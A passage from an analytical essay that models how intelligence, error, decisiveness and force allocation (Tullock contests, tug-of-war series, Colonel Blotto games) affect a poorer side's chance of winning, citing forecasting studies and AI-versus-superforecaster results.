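The math is the same as in the race between two atoms, except that the side with the smaller error wins instead of the one that decays first. A's odds of winning are B's average error divided by A's. If A's errors are a tenth the size of B's, A wins 10/11 of the time, or about 91%, which is what an effort multiplier of 10 gives at R = 1 and m = 1. When the ceilings are equal, reducing errors therefore has the same effect as an effort multiplier, and A always wins if it makes no errors.

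The comparison breaks down if A has fewer resources and these lower its ceiling. If A's ceiling is lower than B's by an amount c, B's error must exceed A's by more than c for A to win. A's chance is the one above times exp(−c / B's average error). A faultless A wins with probability:

exp(−c / B's average error)

In the running example, if each side's ceiling is the logarithm of its resources and its average error is 1.28 on that scale, its typical output is a little over a quarter of what it could have achieved.

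| A's average error | R = 1/10 | R = 1 | R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as B's | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| A tenth of B's | 15% | 91% | >99.9% |
| None | 17% | 100% | 100% |

Fewer errors now help A at every level of resources, but they help much less when A is an underdog than when it is B's equal. At R = 1/10, cutting A's error rate from B's level to zero only doubles A's chance of winning. Most of that gain comes from the first tenfold reduction, and a second would add just over one percentage point. By contrast, an effort multiplier of 10 would give A an even chance, and a multiplier of 100 would give it a 92% chance.

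An underdog that makes no mistakes still depends on its opponent's mistakes to win. If B's average error halves, A's chance of winning falls from 17% to 3%. Noughts and crosses is an extreme case, since perfect play always leads to a draw unless the opponent makes a mistake.

How much this limits intelligence depends on whether resources set the ceiling. If A could invent a weapon or strategy that B has not thought of, A's ceiling would rise, and that would have to be modeled as a multiplier or something stronger. The ceiling model seems right for intelligence that helps a side carry out known methods properly, but it leaves out the most important effect of intelligence that discovers new ones.

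### Own error, the opponent's error and chance in the world

Noise in a contest has at least three sources: A's errors, B's errors, and events that neither side controls, such as a sudden storm. Fu and Lu (2008), in *A Micro Foundation of Generalized Multi-Prize Lottery Contests*, also allow for mistakes in observing performance, such as a judge misreading two good entries. These mistakes belong with the events that neither side controls, unless one side can influence the judge.

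Being more careful reduces only A's own errors. A may also provoke more errors in B, for instance by creating situations that confuse B. This is a different skill, and it is most valuable when A is behind, because a poorer A wins mainly through B's mistakes.

Chance in the world limits both. If it contributes as much noise to the normal model as each side does, again with a standard deviation of 1.28, A wins 85% of the time at R = 10, and removing all of A's own noise raises that to 90%. If a fifth of contests come down to a coin toss whatever the sides do, A cannot win more than 90% overall, even if it makes no errors and has far more resources and a very large multiplier.

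The line between error and chance depends partly on what a side can know. A fleet that sails into a storm is unlucky if it had no weather forecast, but it has made an error if the forecast showed the storm. A more intelligent side might predict some events that others treat as luck, and arguments that chaos limits AI are about how many such events can be predicted. To find out how much noise and missing information each contribute to people's mistakes, researchers need a task where they can measure the two separately.

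### Noise in human forecasts

Forecasting is such a task. In forecasting tournaments, participants give probabilities for events such as elections and wars, and organisers compare these with what happens. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

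The BIN model in *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) divides forecasters' inaccuracy into three parts. Bias is a systematic tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is how much of the relevant evidence a forecaster uses. Noise is variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome.

They illustrate the three parts with a forecaster who has to predict whether two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads. Someone who knows nothing about the tosses should answer 25%, which gives an average Brier score of 0.19. Learning the result of the first toss is information, and improves the score to 0.125. Wrongly believing that the coin lands heads 60% of the time is bias, and worsens the score to 0.20. Mistaking an unrelated toss for the first one is noise, and worsens it to 0.25.

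The noisy forecaster answers 0% half the time and 50% the other half, which averages to the correct 25%. Its score is still worse, because errors in either direction lower it. This supports the ceiling model, because random errors can make a judgement too high or too low, but they mostly worsen the performance that depends on it. A general who misjudges the enemy's strength will send too many troops or too few, and either is worse than sending the right number.

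Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The organisers trained some participants in probabilistic reasoning and put some into teams. At the end of each year they named the top 2% "superforecasters" and let them work together. The table shows how much each part of the model contributed to the better group's advantage 30 days before the answer was known. Contributions are given as a percentage of the other group's Brier score.

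| Comparison | Less noise | Less bias | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained individuals against untrained individuals | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Trained teams against trained individuals | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| Superforecasters against untrained individuals | 23.5% | 15.0% | 8.1% |

Noise reduction accounts for about half of the superforecasters' estimated advantage over untrained individuals. It also explains almost all the benefit of training, even though the organisers designed it to reduce bias. The researchers conclude that superforecasters succeed more through discipline than through unusually perceptive reading of the news. They estimate that removing all noise from an ordinary group's forecasts would cut its Brier score by roughly 50%, removing all bias would cut it by about 25%, and perfect information would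 eliminate the rest.

These figures are the best evidence here that being better at a mental task can largely mean being less noisy, but they have weaknesses. The organisers chose superforecasters for their good scores, which very noisy forecasters could hardly achieve. The model also counts any variation it cannot connect with the outcome as noise, and the authors acknowledge that this may include systematic effects they did not model. Finally, the forecasters could not influence the events they predicted, whereas a side in a war or a market can also gain by thinking of something new to do.

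In the last ten days or so before a question closed, superforecasters became more biased than ordinary trained teams because they pushed their forecasts too close to zero. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters were trying to finish first. Moving a forecast from 5% to 0.5% improves the score slightly if the event doesn't happen, but brings a heavier penalty if it does. A forecaster who cares only about first place may accept that risk, as a contestant in a crowded field does.

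A richer side can also reduce noise by paying for more opinions. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging of forecasts improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. If the errors are independent, averaging ten equally noisy forecasts cuts the noise variance by 90%. A less intelligent B with ten times as many analysts may therefore match A's reliability. Averaging does little to reduce a bias that all the analysts share, and it cannot supply evidence that none of them has.

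### AI forecasters against human experts

AI systems have roughly caught up with expert human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgement about one-off events.

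The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relied on statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own company, disputes the conclusion. Its *Not So Fast* reports that language models have not equalled superforecasters in the company's work for clients, though it describes the sample as small. It also argues that an AI system anchored to market prices will overreact to news whenever the market does. In BIN model terms, such a system would pick up the market's noise along with its information.

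The forecasting platform Metaculus allows a more direct comparison, because people and AI systems answer the same questions there in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be luck (p = 0.94). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

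The highest-scoring individuals are still human. Four of the ten professionals outscored every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

We can't tell from these overall scores whether the bots improved by reducing noise, correcting biases or finding more information. But Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, much worse than the team of the best ten. If the bots had differed only in independent noise, the larger team should have done better, because averaging more forecasts cancels more noise. The weaker bots must have had other faults, such as shared biases or poorer information, that averaging could not remove.

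## Intelligence as a higher decisiveness exponent

When A becomes more careful, A's noise shrinks and B's stays the same. A higher decisiveness exponent m means less noise on both sides, so the whole contest becomes more predictable, whoever happens to be ahead. In the running example, an increase from m = 1 to m = 3 has these effects:

| Resource ratio R | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9% | 0.1% |
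| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 91% | 99.9% |

With a tenth of B's resources, A used to win one contest in eleven and now wins one in a thousand. With equal resources, A gains nothing. Hirshleifer called m the "mass effect parameter" in 1989, which fits because m determines how much a larger mass of resources counts.

If A also has an effort multiplier a, its odds are (aR)^m to one, and the logarithm of the odds is m × ln(aR). A higher m increases an existing advantage but cannot change which side has it, so it helps A only if aR exceeds 1, meaning that a is above the break-even multiplier 1/R. At R = 1/10, going from m = 1 to m = 3 cuts A's chance from 33% to 11% if a = 5, leaves it at 50% if a = 10, and raises it from 67% to 89% if a = 20.

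This makes the exponent m a poor way to represent the intelligence of one side. If greater intelligence on one side raised m, that side would gain nothing against an opponent with equal resources and would do worse against a richer one. A high exponent is more plausible as a description of contests in which both sides are intelligent. A grandmaster who is a queen ahead of another grandmaster will almost certainly win, whereas beginners often give such leads back. But m then describes the general level of play, and any superiority of A over B has to enter elsewhere in the function.

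### A separate exponent for each side

A modeler might try to avoid the problem by giving each side its own exponent, so that intelligence raises only A's:

P(A wins) = x_A^mA / (x_A^mA + x_B^mB)

Hausken (2016), in *Additive Multi-Effort Contests*, reports that economists generally treat decisiveness as a property of the contest, and that he knew of no model in which it differs between players. Cornes and Hartley's *Asymmetric contests with general technologies* had already allowed it to differ by giving each contestant its own production function. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) also gives each contestant its own exponent and coefficient.

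Unequal exponents violate the axiom about rescaling efforts, and the consequences are worse than they may sound. Suppose A's exponent is 2 and B's is 1, and A has $1,000 against B's $10,000. A's chance depends on how we write these sums down:

| Unit | A's effort | B's effort | A's score | B's score | A's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of dollars | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Hundreds of dollars | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
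| Tens of dollars | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 91% |

The budgets are the same in every row, so the formula has no meaning until the modeler specifies a reference level of effort, x0, the level at which two sides spending the same amount have equal chances. The scores are then (x_A/x0)^mA and (x_B/x0)^mB, and the unit cancels. The rows of the table correspond to reference levels of $1,000, $100 and $10, which are three different claims about the world, and the exponents alone don't determine which one the modeler is making.

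The coefficients in He and colleagues' formula can keep the contestants' chances from depending on the unit of effort, provided that the coefficients change with the unit. When He and colleagues re-express effort as a fraction of the prize, they multiply each coefficient by the prize raised to that contestant's exponent. They also justify their formula by the axiom that scaling everybody's effort by the same factor changes nobody's chances, but the formula satisfies that axiom only when all the exponents are equal. *Outcome Disclosure and Temporal Refinement in Multi-Battle Team Contests* (2026) correctly states that the contestants' scores must grow as a common power of effort. It adds that a formula that depends only on the ratio of outputs can still fail the axiom for budgets, because multiplying both budgets by ten need not multiply both outputs by the same factor.

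Once the reference level is fixed, the effect of scale is a real prediction. If A has an exponent of 2, its opponent has an exponent of 1, and their efforts are equal, A wins 9% of the time when both efforts are a tenth of the reference level and 91% of the time when they are ten times that level. The higher exponent is therefore a disadvantage in small contests, which is an odd property for intelligence to have.

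The idea makes more sense if the exponents describe how well each side uses additional people. Suppose one person from A is evenly matched with one person from B, but B's people duplicate one another's work, so B's exponent is 0.5 and A's is 1. Then 10 of A's people match 100 of B's, and 100 match 10,000. The reference level is one person, which we could check with one-on-one contests. We could estimate the exponents by measuring how each side's output grows with its headcount. No constant multiplier reproduces this advantage in organization.

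If both sides choose their spending, each spends its own exponent times A's chance of winning, times B's chance, times the value of the prize. In this example A always spends twice as much as B, whereas with a common exponent they would spend the same. A's chance now also depends on the size of the prize, rising from 50% when the prize is worth twice the reference effort to 87% when it is worth 200 times the reference effort.

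He and colleagues show that a contestant whose exponent m is above 1 competes only if its chance of winning is at least (m − 1)/m, and otherwise spends nothing. As its rivals spend more, it therefore drops out abruptly instead of gradually reducing its spending to zero. For an exponent of 3 the minimum chance is 67%, so two contestants with that exponent cannot both find it worthwhile to compete with fixed budgets.

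### Repeated battles

If m is a property of the contest, a player can change it only by changing the contest. The most familiar way is to fight more than once. Suppose A and B fight a series of battles with the same efforts each time, and the first side to get K battles ahead wins the war. Economists call this a tug-of-war. In a single battle, A's odds are R^m to one. In the war, they are exactly R^(mK) to one, so the tug-of-war multiplies the exponent by K.

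To see why, take any sequence of battles that ends with A three ahead, and swap the winner of every battle so that B ends three ahead. A has three more victories than B in the original sequence and three fewer in the swapped one, so the original is R^(3m) times as likely. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so it also gives A's odds of winning the war. Requiring a lead of three therefore turns m = 1 into m = 3, and at R = 1/10 it reduces A's chance of winning from 9% to 0.1%. Such a war lasts fewer than four battles on average when one side has ten times the other's resources, and nine when their resources are equal.

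A fixed number of battles has a similar effect. The table shows a side's chance of winning a majority of them, given three different chances of winning a single battle.

| Format | 51% per battle | 60% per battle | 9% per battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single battle | 51% | 60% | 9% |
| Best of 3 | 51% | 65% | 2% |
| Best of 11 | 53% | 75% | 0.02% |
| Best of 101 | 58% | 98% | practically 0 |

At m = 1, a side with 1.5 times its rival's resources has a 60% chance of winning. Raising that chance to 98% in a single battle would require an m of about 9.5. A series of battles matches the ratio form only approximately, because the equivalent exponent varies with the resource ratio. A best of 11 is equivalent to an exponent of about 2.8 for a side with 1.5 times its rival's resources, but about 3.8 for a side with ten times as much. Between near equals, the equivalent exponent grows with the square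 root of the number of battles, so doubling it takes four times as many battles. A side that wins 60% of battles needs a series of about 40 to win the series 90% of the time, while a side that wins 51% needs about 4,100.

Repetition has the same effect as any other increase in m. It makes the favorite more likely to win, so A gains from it only if A has a better than even chance of winning each battle.

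More attempts do not always raise the exponent. The dissertation *Essays on the Theory of Conflict* analyzes a contest in which the sides play rounds until one passes a threshold of success, as in a race to make a discovery. When success in each round is very unlikely, the chance of winning approaches the ordinary ratio form. Playing the rounds twice as fast brings the discovery forward but does not change who is likely to make it. Repetition can raise m only when victory depends on a majority or a lead, so that the two sides' lucky wins can cancel out.

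### When the rounds are not independent

These calculations assume that the rounds are independent, so that once we know both sides' chances in a battle, the result of one battle doesn't help us predict the next. Suppose instead that A goes to war with a theory of how B will fight. In half of all wars the theory is right and A wins 90% of the battles, and in the other half it is wrong and A wins 30%. A's chance in a single battle is 60%, as before. But over a best of 101, A almost always wins the wars in which the theory is right and almost always loses the others, so repetition reduces its chance of winning from 60% to about 50%.

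Even a small amount of noise shared across rounds limits the stronger side's chance of winning a long series. In the model with normally distributed noise, suppose a tenth of the variance in the gap between the two performances comes from something that affects every round alike, such as the weather or a flaw in A's equipment. A side with a 60% chance of winning each round then has at most a 79% chance of winning the series, however many rounds it plays. If half the variance is shared, the limit is 64%. A side that corrects its mistakes between rounds can do better, but it does so by improving its own play, which is closer to a rising multiplier than to a higher m.

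Rounds can also be linked because the winner of one enters the next with more resources. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, argues that this makes one side likely to end up dominant unless decisiveness is fairly low. Early luck can then make the weaker side the stronger one, and further battles will reinforce its advantage instead of averaging out the luck.

Battles are linked even without captured territory if the sides choose their effort anew before each one. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies two equally able players in such a series. When one wins early by luck, the other becomes discouraged and cuts its effort, so the leader can win easily. In a very long tug-of-war, the leader's chance of winning each further battle approaches 100% as its lead grows, even while the finish is still far away. A long series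 may therefore be effectively decided after a few battles, and the 98% in the table holds only if both sides keep up the same effort throughout.

Deng and colleagues attribute the discouragement to rules that count wins regardless of their order. If a player must instead win K battles in a row, one victory by the laggard wipes out the leader's progress, and both have reason to keep fighting.

### Choosing the pace, the arena or the rules

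A faster side may be able to fit more rounds into the same period, but the effect depends on whether its opponent takes part in them. Suppose A has a tenth of B's resources, m = 1, and A is eleven times as fast. If A makes eleven attempts in the time it would otherwise make one, while B continues at its old pace, A has an effort multiplier of 11 and wins 52% of the time. If A instead turns a single battle into a best-of-11 series, it wins 0.02% of the time. A poorer side should therefore use its speed to act while its opponent cannot respond, rather than to force its opponent into more engagements.

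Another way to change m is to choose where to fight. If A can choose between an arena with m = 0.5 and one with m = 2, it should take the first when it is weaker and the second when it is stronger. This gives it a 24% chance of winning instead of 1% at R = 1/10, and 99% instead of 76% at R = 10. Intelligence would then be control over m, and it would help A whether A is weaker or stronger. The benefit to an underdog is limited, though, because even a pure lottery gives it only a 50% chance. B also prefers the opposite arena, so the choice of arena is itself a contest. If A looks for an arena where cleverness counts for more, such as a court instead of a battlefield, it raises its multiplier a, which can take its chance past 50%.

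In most organized contests neither side chooses m. An organizer or legislator can set it through the size of a jury, the technical limits on racing cars or the tie-breaking rules of soccer, which are examples from Sahm (2022), *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players*. Sahm notes that in 2012 France cut its juries from nine jurors to six at first instance and from twelve to nine on appeal. Wang (2010), in *Punishment and Accuracy Level in Contests*, observes that FIFA replaced replays with penalty shootouts in 1976, although a shootout is closer to a random draw than a replay is.

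Table tennis changed its rules twice within a year, with opposite effects on decisiveness. In October 2000 its international federation introduced a larger ball, which slowed the game and, according to Sahm, made results less noisy. In 2001 the federation shortened games from 21 points to 11. Ignoring the rule that a player must win by two points, someone who wins 55% of points wins about 74% of games to 21 but only 68% of games to 11.

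### Accuracy as the organizer's choice

Wang suggests that one reason for the shorter games was China's dominance, which left other teams with little incentive to try. He treats m as the accuracy with which an organizer identifies the better contestant. A teacher who judges an essay contest, for example, can raise m by spending longer on each essay. Wang then looks for the m that maximizes the total effort of two contestants with unequal ability. He does not test whether table tennis players trained harder after the change, but his model explains why they might have.

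In the model, A pays less than B for each unit of effort, which amounts to an effort multiplier a. Both value the prize equally and choose how much to spend. Wang's equations give these results:

| A's multiplier a | m that maximizes total effort | A's chance at that m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.38 | 72% |
| 6 | 0.86 | 82% |
| 10 | 0.67 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.34 | 82% |

The accuracy m that maximizes effort falls as the ability gap widens. Once A is more than about 3.6 times as effective as B, this m is the one that gives A an 82% chance of winning.

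This is because m affects spending in two ways. A higher m makes the odds more sensitive to effort, which encourages both sides to spend. It also makes A more likely to win, which discourages both sides because effort matters less when the outcome is nearly certain. With a = 10, each side spends 9.1% of the prize's value at m = 0.5, 9.7% at m = 0.67 and 8.3% at m = 1. When the sides are evenly matched, a higher m creates no favorite, so only the first effect remains and total effort rises up to m = 2.

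Sahm studies players who value the prize differently, and compares several aims an organizer might have. The chances of winning are the same as in Wang's model if the ratio of the two valuations equals a. The stronger player's chance rises until m = 2 and then stays flat, so an organizer who wants to maximize it can choose any m of 2 or more. When the ratio is 10, that chance is 91% at m = 1 and 95% from m = 2 upward.

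With fixed and equal budgets, a multiplier of 10 would give A a 99% chance of winning at m = 2 and almost 100% at higher exponents. When both sides choose their budgets, A's chance stops at 95% because the extra spending needed for certainty is not worth it to A. No single pair of budgets is stable when m is this high. In the equilibrium that Wang describes for m of 2 or more, B stays out 90% of the time and wins half of the contests it enters. Raising m further does not change this pattern, so it no longer helps the stronger side.

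Sahm also considers organizers with mixed aims. A political party, for example, may want to select its best candidate without exhausting the contenders' money before the main election. For a tenfold gap, greater accuracy between m = 1.08 and m = 2 selects the stronger contender more often and reduces total spending. Such a party should therefore never choose an m inside that range, since a slightly higher one would serve both aims.

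When both sides value the prize equally and choose their spending, R is 1, so by the sign rule a higher m improves A's chance of winning whenever its multiplier is above 1. A's expected gain can still fall, however. If A is only 20% more effective than B, raising m from 0 to 1 increases A's chance from 50% to 55% but cuts its expected gain from 50% of the prize to 30%, because both sides now spend heavily. Wang finds that, as long as stable budgets exist, a higher m is sure to benefit the abler contestant only when that contestant is at least 2.7 times as effective as its rival. A higher m always hurts the weaker contestant.

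## Intelligence as better allocation of the same resources

The contest success functions considered so far describe each side's effort with a single number, which leaves out how the side distributes that effort. The distribution can matter more than the total. Suppose B has 12 divisions on three fronts, A has 8, and the larger force wins each front. If B places 6, 4 and 2, A can abandon the first front, send 5 and 3 to the others, and win both. If B places 4 on each front, A can win only one, because winning two would take 10 divisions. The resource ratio R is 2/3 in both cases, and A's troops are no better than B's.

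How much a more intelligent side can gain by placing its forces better depends on what each side knows about the other's plan.

### Colonel Blotto and General Lotto

The standard model of this problem is the Colonel Blotto game, which Émile Borel introduced in 1921. Two sides simultaneously divide fixed budgets across several fronts. The side with the larger force on a front wins it, and each side tries to win as many fronts as it can. On any single front, this rule is the ratio form with an infinite m.

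A side with a fixed plan is easy to beat, since a rival who guesses the plan can send slightly more than that side does to its weak fronts and nothing to its strong ones. Both sides therefore do best to choose their allocations at random, but the right probabilities are hard to find. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, credit the economist Brian Roberson with solving the game for unequal budgets and three or more equally valuable fronts, 85 years after Borel posed it.

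The General Lotto game is an easier version of the Blotto game in which each side has to keep to its budget only on average. A side can therefore draw its force for each front separately. With hundreds of fronts, high and low draws cancel and the total comes out close to the budget. For equally valuable fronts, the two games give the weaker side, A, the same share as long as there are at least 2/R fronts, or 20 when R = 1/10. With fewer than ten fronts at that ratio, A wins nothing in the Blotto game, because B can send more than A's whole army to every front.

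### Three results for a poorer side

We scale forces so that B averages 1 per front and A averages R, with R no greater than 1. Ties go to A, so we don't need to add tiny margins.

If neither side sees the other's plan, B's best plan is to draw each front's force uniformly between 0 and 2. A's best plan is to leave a share 1 − R of the fronts empty and draw from the same range on the rest. A is then present on a share R of the fronts and wins half of those, so it takes R/2 overall. Neither side can improve on this:

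- Against B's plan, a force of x wins a front with probability x/2, up to x = 2. Each unit of force therefore buys A half a front wherever A sends it, and A's R units buy R/2.
- Against A's plan, a force of x on a front leaves A with a chance of R(1 − x/2) there. Since B's forces average 1, A's chances average R/2 however B arranges its forces, and B does worse if it sends more than 2 to any front.

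Now suppose A sees B's plan and B doesn't expect this. A matches B on the fronts where B is weakest and ignores the others. If A takes every front where B has at most c, it takes a share c/2 of the fronts. B's average force on them is c/2, so A needs c/2 × c/2 = c²/4 to match it. A's resources run out when c²/4 = R, so c = 2√R and A's share is √R. At R = 1/10, A takes every front where B has at most 0.63, which is 32% of them.

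If B expects A to see its plan, it should put a force of exactly 1 on every front. Every front then takes the same force to win, and A has enough to win a share R of them. B can't reduce A's share below R because, for example, the most lightly defended tenth of the fronts never holds more than a tenth of B's forces.

| What the sides know | Formula for R ≤ 1 | R = 1/10 | R = 1 | R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
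| Neither sees the other's plan | R/2 | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| A sees B's plan, B expects it | R | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| A sees B's plan, B doesn't expect it | √R | 32% | 100% | 100% |

At R = 1/10, A gains at most 27 percentage points from seeing B's plan. Of these, 5 come from A's information and 22 from B's mistaken belief that its plan is secret.

We can also convert these gains into effort multipliers. When neither side sees the other's plan, a multiplier of a gives A a share of aR/2, provided that aR is at most 1. At R = 1/10, seeing B's plan is worth a multiplier of 2 if B expects it and 6.3 if B doesn't. At R = 1/100, the multipliers are 2 and 20. Surprise is worth a larger multiplier to a poorer side because a smaller army can concentrate on the weakest fronts, so no constant multiplier can represent the effect of surprise.

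Secrecy has much the same effect as noise. The larger force at a front always wins it, but a side with a tenth of its rival's resources still wins 5% of the fronts because its rival doesn't know where it will deploy. In the ratio form, an exponent m of about 1.3 would give the same share.

### From fronts to victory

These percentages are shares of the fronts, which can be very different from the chance of winning the war. If winning the war requires taking most of the fronts, A always loses when it reliably takes 32% of them. To take half the fronts, A needs a quarter of B's resources if B doesn't expect A to see its plan, and half of B's resources if B spreads them evenly. B would also choose a different plan if it cared only about winning a majority. Paarporn and Marden report that economists have worked out the optimal strategies for majority contests only for three fronts.

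The opposite case is a defender who must hold every front, as when an attacker needs only one way into a computer network. Paarporn and Marden give the solution when both sides play optimally and neither sees the other's plan. The attacker puts everything on one front chosen at random, and the defender puts the same random amount on all of them. The attacker's chance is what it would be on a single front with its budget multiplied by the number of fronts. For an attacker with a tenth of the defender's resources, that gives:

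| Fronts B must hold | A's chance of breaking through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 75% |
| 100 | 95% |

If A were the defender and had to hold ten fronts with a tenth of B's resources, its chance of success would be 0.5%. Choosing which kind of war to fight can therefore matter more to a poor side than placing its troops well within one. An intelligent A would look for objectives that require only one success, and for routes of attack that B has not thought to defend.

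### Trading strength for information

A may see only part of B's plan. Brethouwer, van Ginkel and Lindelauf (2024), in *General Lotto Games with Scouts*, study a problem from the Dutch defence ministry in which drones may spot enemy troops on their way to a front. With probability u, A learns how large a force B has sent to a front and can match it or stay away. B knows about the drones but not which fronts they will reveal.

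If A is poorer than B, its share of fronts is (u + R)/2 until u reaches R, and then stays at R. With a tenth of B's resources, A's share is 5% with no scouting, 7.5% if it sees 5% of the fronts and 10% if it sees a tenth of them. Seeing the rest adds nothing, because A has no troops left to exploit what it sees and B can remove the weakly defended fronts by spreading its forces evenly. With equal resources, A's share rises steadily from 50% with no scouting to 100% when it sees every front. This kind of information therefore complements strength, because a side needs troops to use it.

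A may instead know something about the fronts. *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games* (Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) analyzes three fronts, one of which is more valuable than the others. A knows which one, while B knows only that each front is equally likely to be the valuable one. The table shows A's share of the total value, according to the paper's formulas.

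| Value of each minor front | R = 1/10 | R = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 15% | 67% |
| Half the main front's value | 7.5% | 35% |
| A doesn't know which front is which | 5% | 25% |

In the first row, A sends everything to the only front that matters, while B must guard all three. A's knowledge is equivalent to an effort multiplier of 3. If the two start with equal budgets, A could give up two thirds of its resources in exchange for this knowledge and still take half the value. By the same reasoning, knowing which one of 20 fronts matters would be equivalent to a multiplier of 20.

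This advantage is more robust than the one from knowing B's plan, because B can't remove it by rearranging its forces. But it shrinks quickly when the minor fronts have some value. If A has half as many resources as B, it takes more than half the total value only if each minor front is worth less than about 18% of the main one.

Paarporn and colleagues find that, with two fronts and fixed budgets, A never takes more than half the value if it has fewer resources than B, whatever it knows. If A has 70% of B's resources and one front is worth twice the other, knowing which front is worth more raises A's share from 33% to 40%. If A has less than half of B's resources, B can take both fronts regardless of A's knowledge.

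### When each front is itself a gamble

Allocation matters less if the larger force on a front doesn't always win. If each front follows the ratio form with m = 1, extra troops on a front have diminishing returns. A side that wants to win as many fronts as possible should therefore spread its forces evenly if its opponent does. Neither side needs to hide its allocation, and at R = 1/10, A wins 9% of the fronts on average.

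If B nevertheless draws its forces uniformly between 0 and 2, A takes 15% by spreading its own evenly. Seeing B's plan and responding optimally raises this to 18%, compared with 32% when the larger force always wins. Most of A's gain comes from B's poor plan, and seeing that plan adds little.

Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, extend the argument for spreading effort evenly to contests where each side chooses its total spending and the prize depends on how many of n battles it wins. If the exponent m in each battle is at most 2/(n + 1), both sides spread their effort evenly under any rule that treats them alike and never penalizes an extra win. This holds even when one side's effort costs much less than the other's. The limit on m is 0.5 for three battles and 0.1 for 19, so the theorem applies only when the battles are very noisy.

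### How people allocate

Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *Multi-dimensional iterative reasoning in action*, tested this kind of skill online with 6,533 people. Each person divided 120 troops over six fronts and then played against everyone else in their group. One group was game theory students in 25 countries, and the other was readers of an Israeli business newspaper. All players had the same resources, so differences in their average scores came entirely from allocation.

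About 11% of players put 20 troops on every front. Among the students, this plan won an average of 2.33 fronts per match, while the best plan, 2–31–31–31–23–2, won 3.83. Two people submitted the best plan, one in each group, and it won both tournaments. With optimal play in the General Lotto game, a side would need about 38% more troops than its rival to win a share of the fronts similar to the best plan's.

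The newspaper's winner explained that many people would abandon one or two fronts or leave a single soldier there, so two soldiers could win these. Others would put 30 on each of four fronts, so 31 would beat them. The winner also guessed correctly that people would neglect the fronts at the edges. The plan isn't good in general, because a rival who knew it could take five of the six fronts with only 94 soldiers, by sending 3, 32, 32, 0, 24 and 3.

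An accurate picture of other people's habits therefore helped players in the tournaments more than depth of reasoning. Arad and Rubinstein classify concentrating on five fronts as one step of reasoning beyond the even split, and concentrating on four as two steps. In the students' tournament, these groups won an average of 3.15 and 3.08 fronts, and players who went a step further and concentrated on three won an average of 2.95. Players who took longer did somewhat better, winning about 0.08 more fronts for each doubling of the time, though this may only be because more careful people take longer.

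We can't say exactly how far these players were from optimal play in their own game. Tied fronts counted as lost for both sides, and *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024) points out that the standard solution does not apply under that rule. But the large differences between plans show that many players made mistakes that others could exploit.

People do better when they can practise. In *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games*, Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2011) had 128 students play repeatedly over eight fronts, with 120 tokens on one side and 200 on the other. The poorer side won 29% of the fronts, close to the theoretical prediction of R/2, or 30%. As predicted, poorer players often abandoned some fronts, while richer ones usually covered them all.

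But the students' choices were not very random. Richer players repeated their previous allocation to a front 52% of the time when opponents changed every round, but only about 18% when they faced the same opponent throughout, presumably because a regular opponent could notice the pattern. An intelligent A would find more to exploit in the first setting but would have less time to discover it. The average result was close to the prediction in both settings, so predictable play gives the other side an advantage only if that side notices the pattern.

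### The minimax ceiling

Blotto is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that such games have a value, an average result that each side can guarantee by playing optimally. In the General Lotto game without scouting, A can guarantee R/2 and B the remaining 1 − R/2. If B draws its forces uniformly between 0 and 2, a superhuman A with a tenth of B's resources takes 5% of the fronts, the same share as any other A with those resources that avoids wasting troops.

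A strategy's exploitability is the most it can lose relative to the value of the game. An even split of 120 troops over six fronts is highly exploitable, because a rival with 120 troops can take five fronts by sending 21 to each. An optimal strategy has zero exploitability, so better allocation can gain a player more than the value of the game only to the extent that the rival makes mistakes.

Heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, illustrates this limit. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) computed a nearly optimal strategy for it in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*. Lecture slides from Swarthmore College put the strategy's exploitability below a thousandth of a big blind per hand, the big blind being a forced bet that sets the scale of the stakes. The dealer's advantage is about a hundred times larger, but it cancels out when the players take turns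 to deal. No opponent, however intelligent, can win more than a tiny amount on average from a program that plays this strategy.

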